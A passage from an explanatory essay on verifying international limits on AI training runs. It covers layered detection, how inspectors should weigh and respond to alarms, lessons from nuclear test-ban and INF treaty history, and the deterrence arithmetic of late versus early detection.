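4. Whistleblower programmes could give employees a safe way to report violations.
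5. Inspectors could interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies could gather evidence without the operator's cooperation.

Each layer is supposed to cover everything from checking declared jobs to finding secret sites, so a detector that only separates training from inference does not qualify. The paper lists such classification as a supplement because it is too coarse to check rules about particular kinds of training or use. The three technical layers need much more development, while the other three could start with little preparation.

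The layers are valuable together because they fail for different reasons. A battery that flattens a site's power draw won't stop an employee from talking. Employees can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, since tampering with many chips or meters usually takes many people. The paper counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, though it predicts that AI could reduce the number of people such projects need.

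But some layers share weaknesses. A government that confined the secret to a few carefully chosen people would weaken all three personnel layers. Network taps that capture only part of the traffic may have to rely on re-execution, as the power sensors do, so an operator that could defeat that check would weaken both layers.

Counting the same evidence twice is a simpler mistake. Suppose two meters on one power supply both raise an alarm. The second alarm mainly shows that the first meter isn't broken, because an innocent job with a training-like rhythm would set off both. If inspectors multiplied the odds by 870 again for the second alarm, they would wrongly raise their estimate from 8% to 99%.

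Extra layers also can't make up for a task that none of them does well. According to the paper, a rational cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection on the weakest task.

### After the alarm

The parties need to agree on how to respond to an alarm before the first one occurs. RUSI's *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute* describes a dispute in which the parties had no such agreement. On 4 December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with their 1987 missile treaty. Russia denied any violation and made accusations of its own. The treaty had allowed on-site inspections for only 13 years, and it had no procedure for short-notice inspections that might have settled the matter.

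*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first asking for clarification and moving to more intrusive and costly measures only if doubts remain. For example, a meter might raise an alarm at three in the morning at a site that has declared inference.

Inspectors would first ask for the job logs. An innocent operator might be able to show that a software update or a bulk evaluation of a model began around the time of the alarm. The explanation would be much stronger if the operator had given inspectors hashes of those logs before the alarm. Studies of arms control recommend a permanent commission of experts from both sides to handle such questions and clear up misunderstandings quickly.

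If the logs don't show what caused the alarm, inspectors can rerun a larger sample of the records from those hours. They can also ask the operator to repeat the declared job while they watch the meter. An honest operator would want this test, because a second alarm would show that the declared job could have caused the first.

A successful rerun should reassure inspectors, but how much depends on how suspicious they were beforehand. Suppose 99% of honest operators would pass, along with 10% of those hiding training. If inspectors had put the chance of hidden training at 8%, a pass would lower it to just under 1%, and they could reasonably close the case. If they had put it at 90%, a pass would lower it only to about 48%.

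In that case inspectors would visit the site, where they could count the chips, look for unmetered power cables, test the meter and interview staff. An innocent operator could open its server cabinets, show that its equipment matched the inventory, and let inspectors run a known training job to compare the readings. The IAEA responds to some unclear findings by taking a complete new inventory of a nuclear plant. A new inventory is slow and expensive, which gives operators a good reason to keep accurate records. A weapons laboratory could offer much less access, so more of its alarms would remain unexplained.

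Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines that a technical secretariat governed by both states would then rule on the alarm. The states would have agreed in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are. An operator could still defend itself at this stage, for example by showing that the same equipment had caused false alarms elsewhere. If a cloud customer did the training, the provider could point out that it had reported the customer before inspectors noticed anything. The secretariat should also be able to rule that an alarm is unexplained and order extra inspections without declaring a violation. For proven breaches, Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as suspending access to the other side's markets.

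These steps could easily take weeks, while 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. Inspectors may therefore need the power to order a temporary pause before they know the cause. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, pausing 10,000 chips for a day would cost about $480,000. If every false alarm led to a one-day pause, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day would make honest operators lose about 0.1% of their computing time, and the interruptions to their services would cause further harm. These losses could be acceptable even when an alarm has only an 8% chance of being real, though such a low chance would be a very poor basis for sanctions.

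### Earthquakes and nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions from far away but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by visiting the site, but they could also use the visit to spy.

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from seismology.

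A similar limit on visits would force AI inspectors to settle most alarms from a distance. At 100 sites, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day produces about 37 false alarms a year. Inspectors would have to resolve at least 30 of them through logs and reruns if they were allowed seven visits, and at least 34 if they were allowed three. Better methods for rerunning computations could therefore make a small number of visits acceptable. Seismologists in 1963 had no equivalent way to resolve alarms remotely.

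The test-ban debate also raised a problem similar to disguised training. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the other signs of a test. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same argument over AI, with opponents presenting every possible disguise as proof that an agreement can't work.

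AMC Insights (2026) likewise found only a partial link between a technology's risk and how strictly arms control agreements verify it. A lower false-alarm rate would help negotiators, but they would still have to decide how many missed training runs to accept.

Daley worries most that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Detailed readings might reveal a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips, so the state restricts access. Inspectors then have less evidence, their governments demand more access to compensate, and the fear of spying grows. Daley proposes monitoring that lets the inspected side check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, along with joint tests before negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such tests for detecting nuclear explosions, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban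 Treaty later used some of their methods. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter test cycles.

### How much certainty is enough?

Panda and James McKeon warn against designing verification around the worst case. They acknowledge that governments find this hard to avoid when the stakes are high. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never stopped influencing American planning. But the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time to respond, a more modest goal than accounting for every gram.

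One argument for imperfect verification is that having none may be worse. FAS's *Inspections Without Inspectors* warned that losing New START's verified limits when the treaty expired in February 2026 would increase mistrust and lead militaries to plan for the worst case. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe the benefit of verification as "greater confidence" that other countries are keeping their commitments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions 90% confidence as a level that inspectors might accept.

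The opposing argument is that the consequences of one missed run could be irreversible. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested on rough equality, with each side able to destroy the other. But a state that gained a large enough lead in AI might keep it permanently. Daley writes that inspectors who discover a run only after someone has copied the model have gained "information, not a warning", because they can't take the model back.

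A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Let G be the value to a state of completing a hidden run, and L the loss it suffers if caught. Suppose inspectors catch 87% of runs. If they always catch them early enough to stop them, cheating pays on average only when:

0.13 × G > 0.87 × L, or G > 6.7 × L

If they catch them only after the state has copied the model, the state gets G either way, and cheating pays when:

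G > 0.87 × L

The same detection rate therefore deters far less when the alarm comes late. Better detectors, faster responses and harsher penalties would all help. But if a state believed that one training run would give it permanent dominance, G could be so large that no realistic penalty would deter it.

That belief is much less plausible for some runs than for others. A run of 10^24 FLOP is smaller than the one that produced DeepSeek-V3, so missing one would probably not decide a contest between major powers today. A run of 10^26 FLOP might matter far more, but it would occupy 100,000 chips for about a month, so inspectors would have time to investigate an alarm and stop the run. Panda's tolerance for some uncertainty therefore seems reasonable in both cases for now. It will become harder to defend if better algorithms let developers train in a few hours a model that now takes a month.
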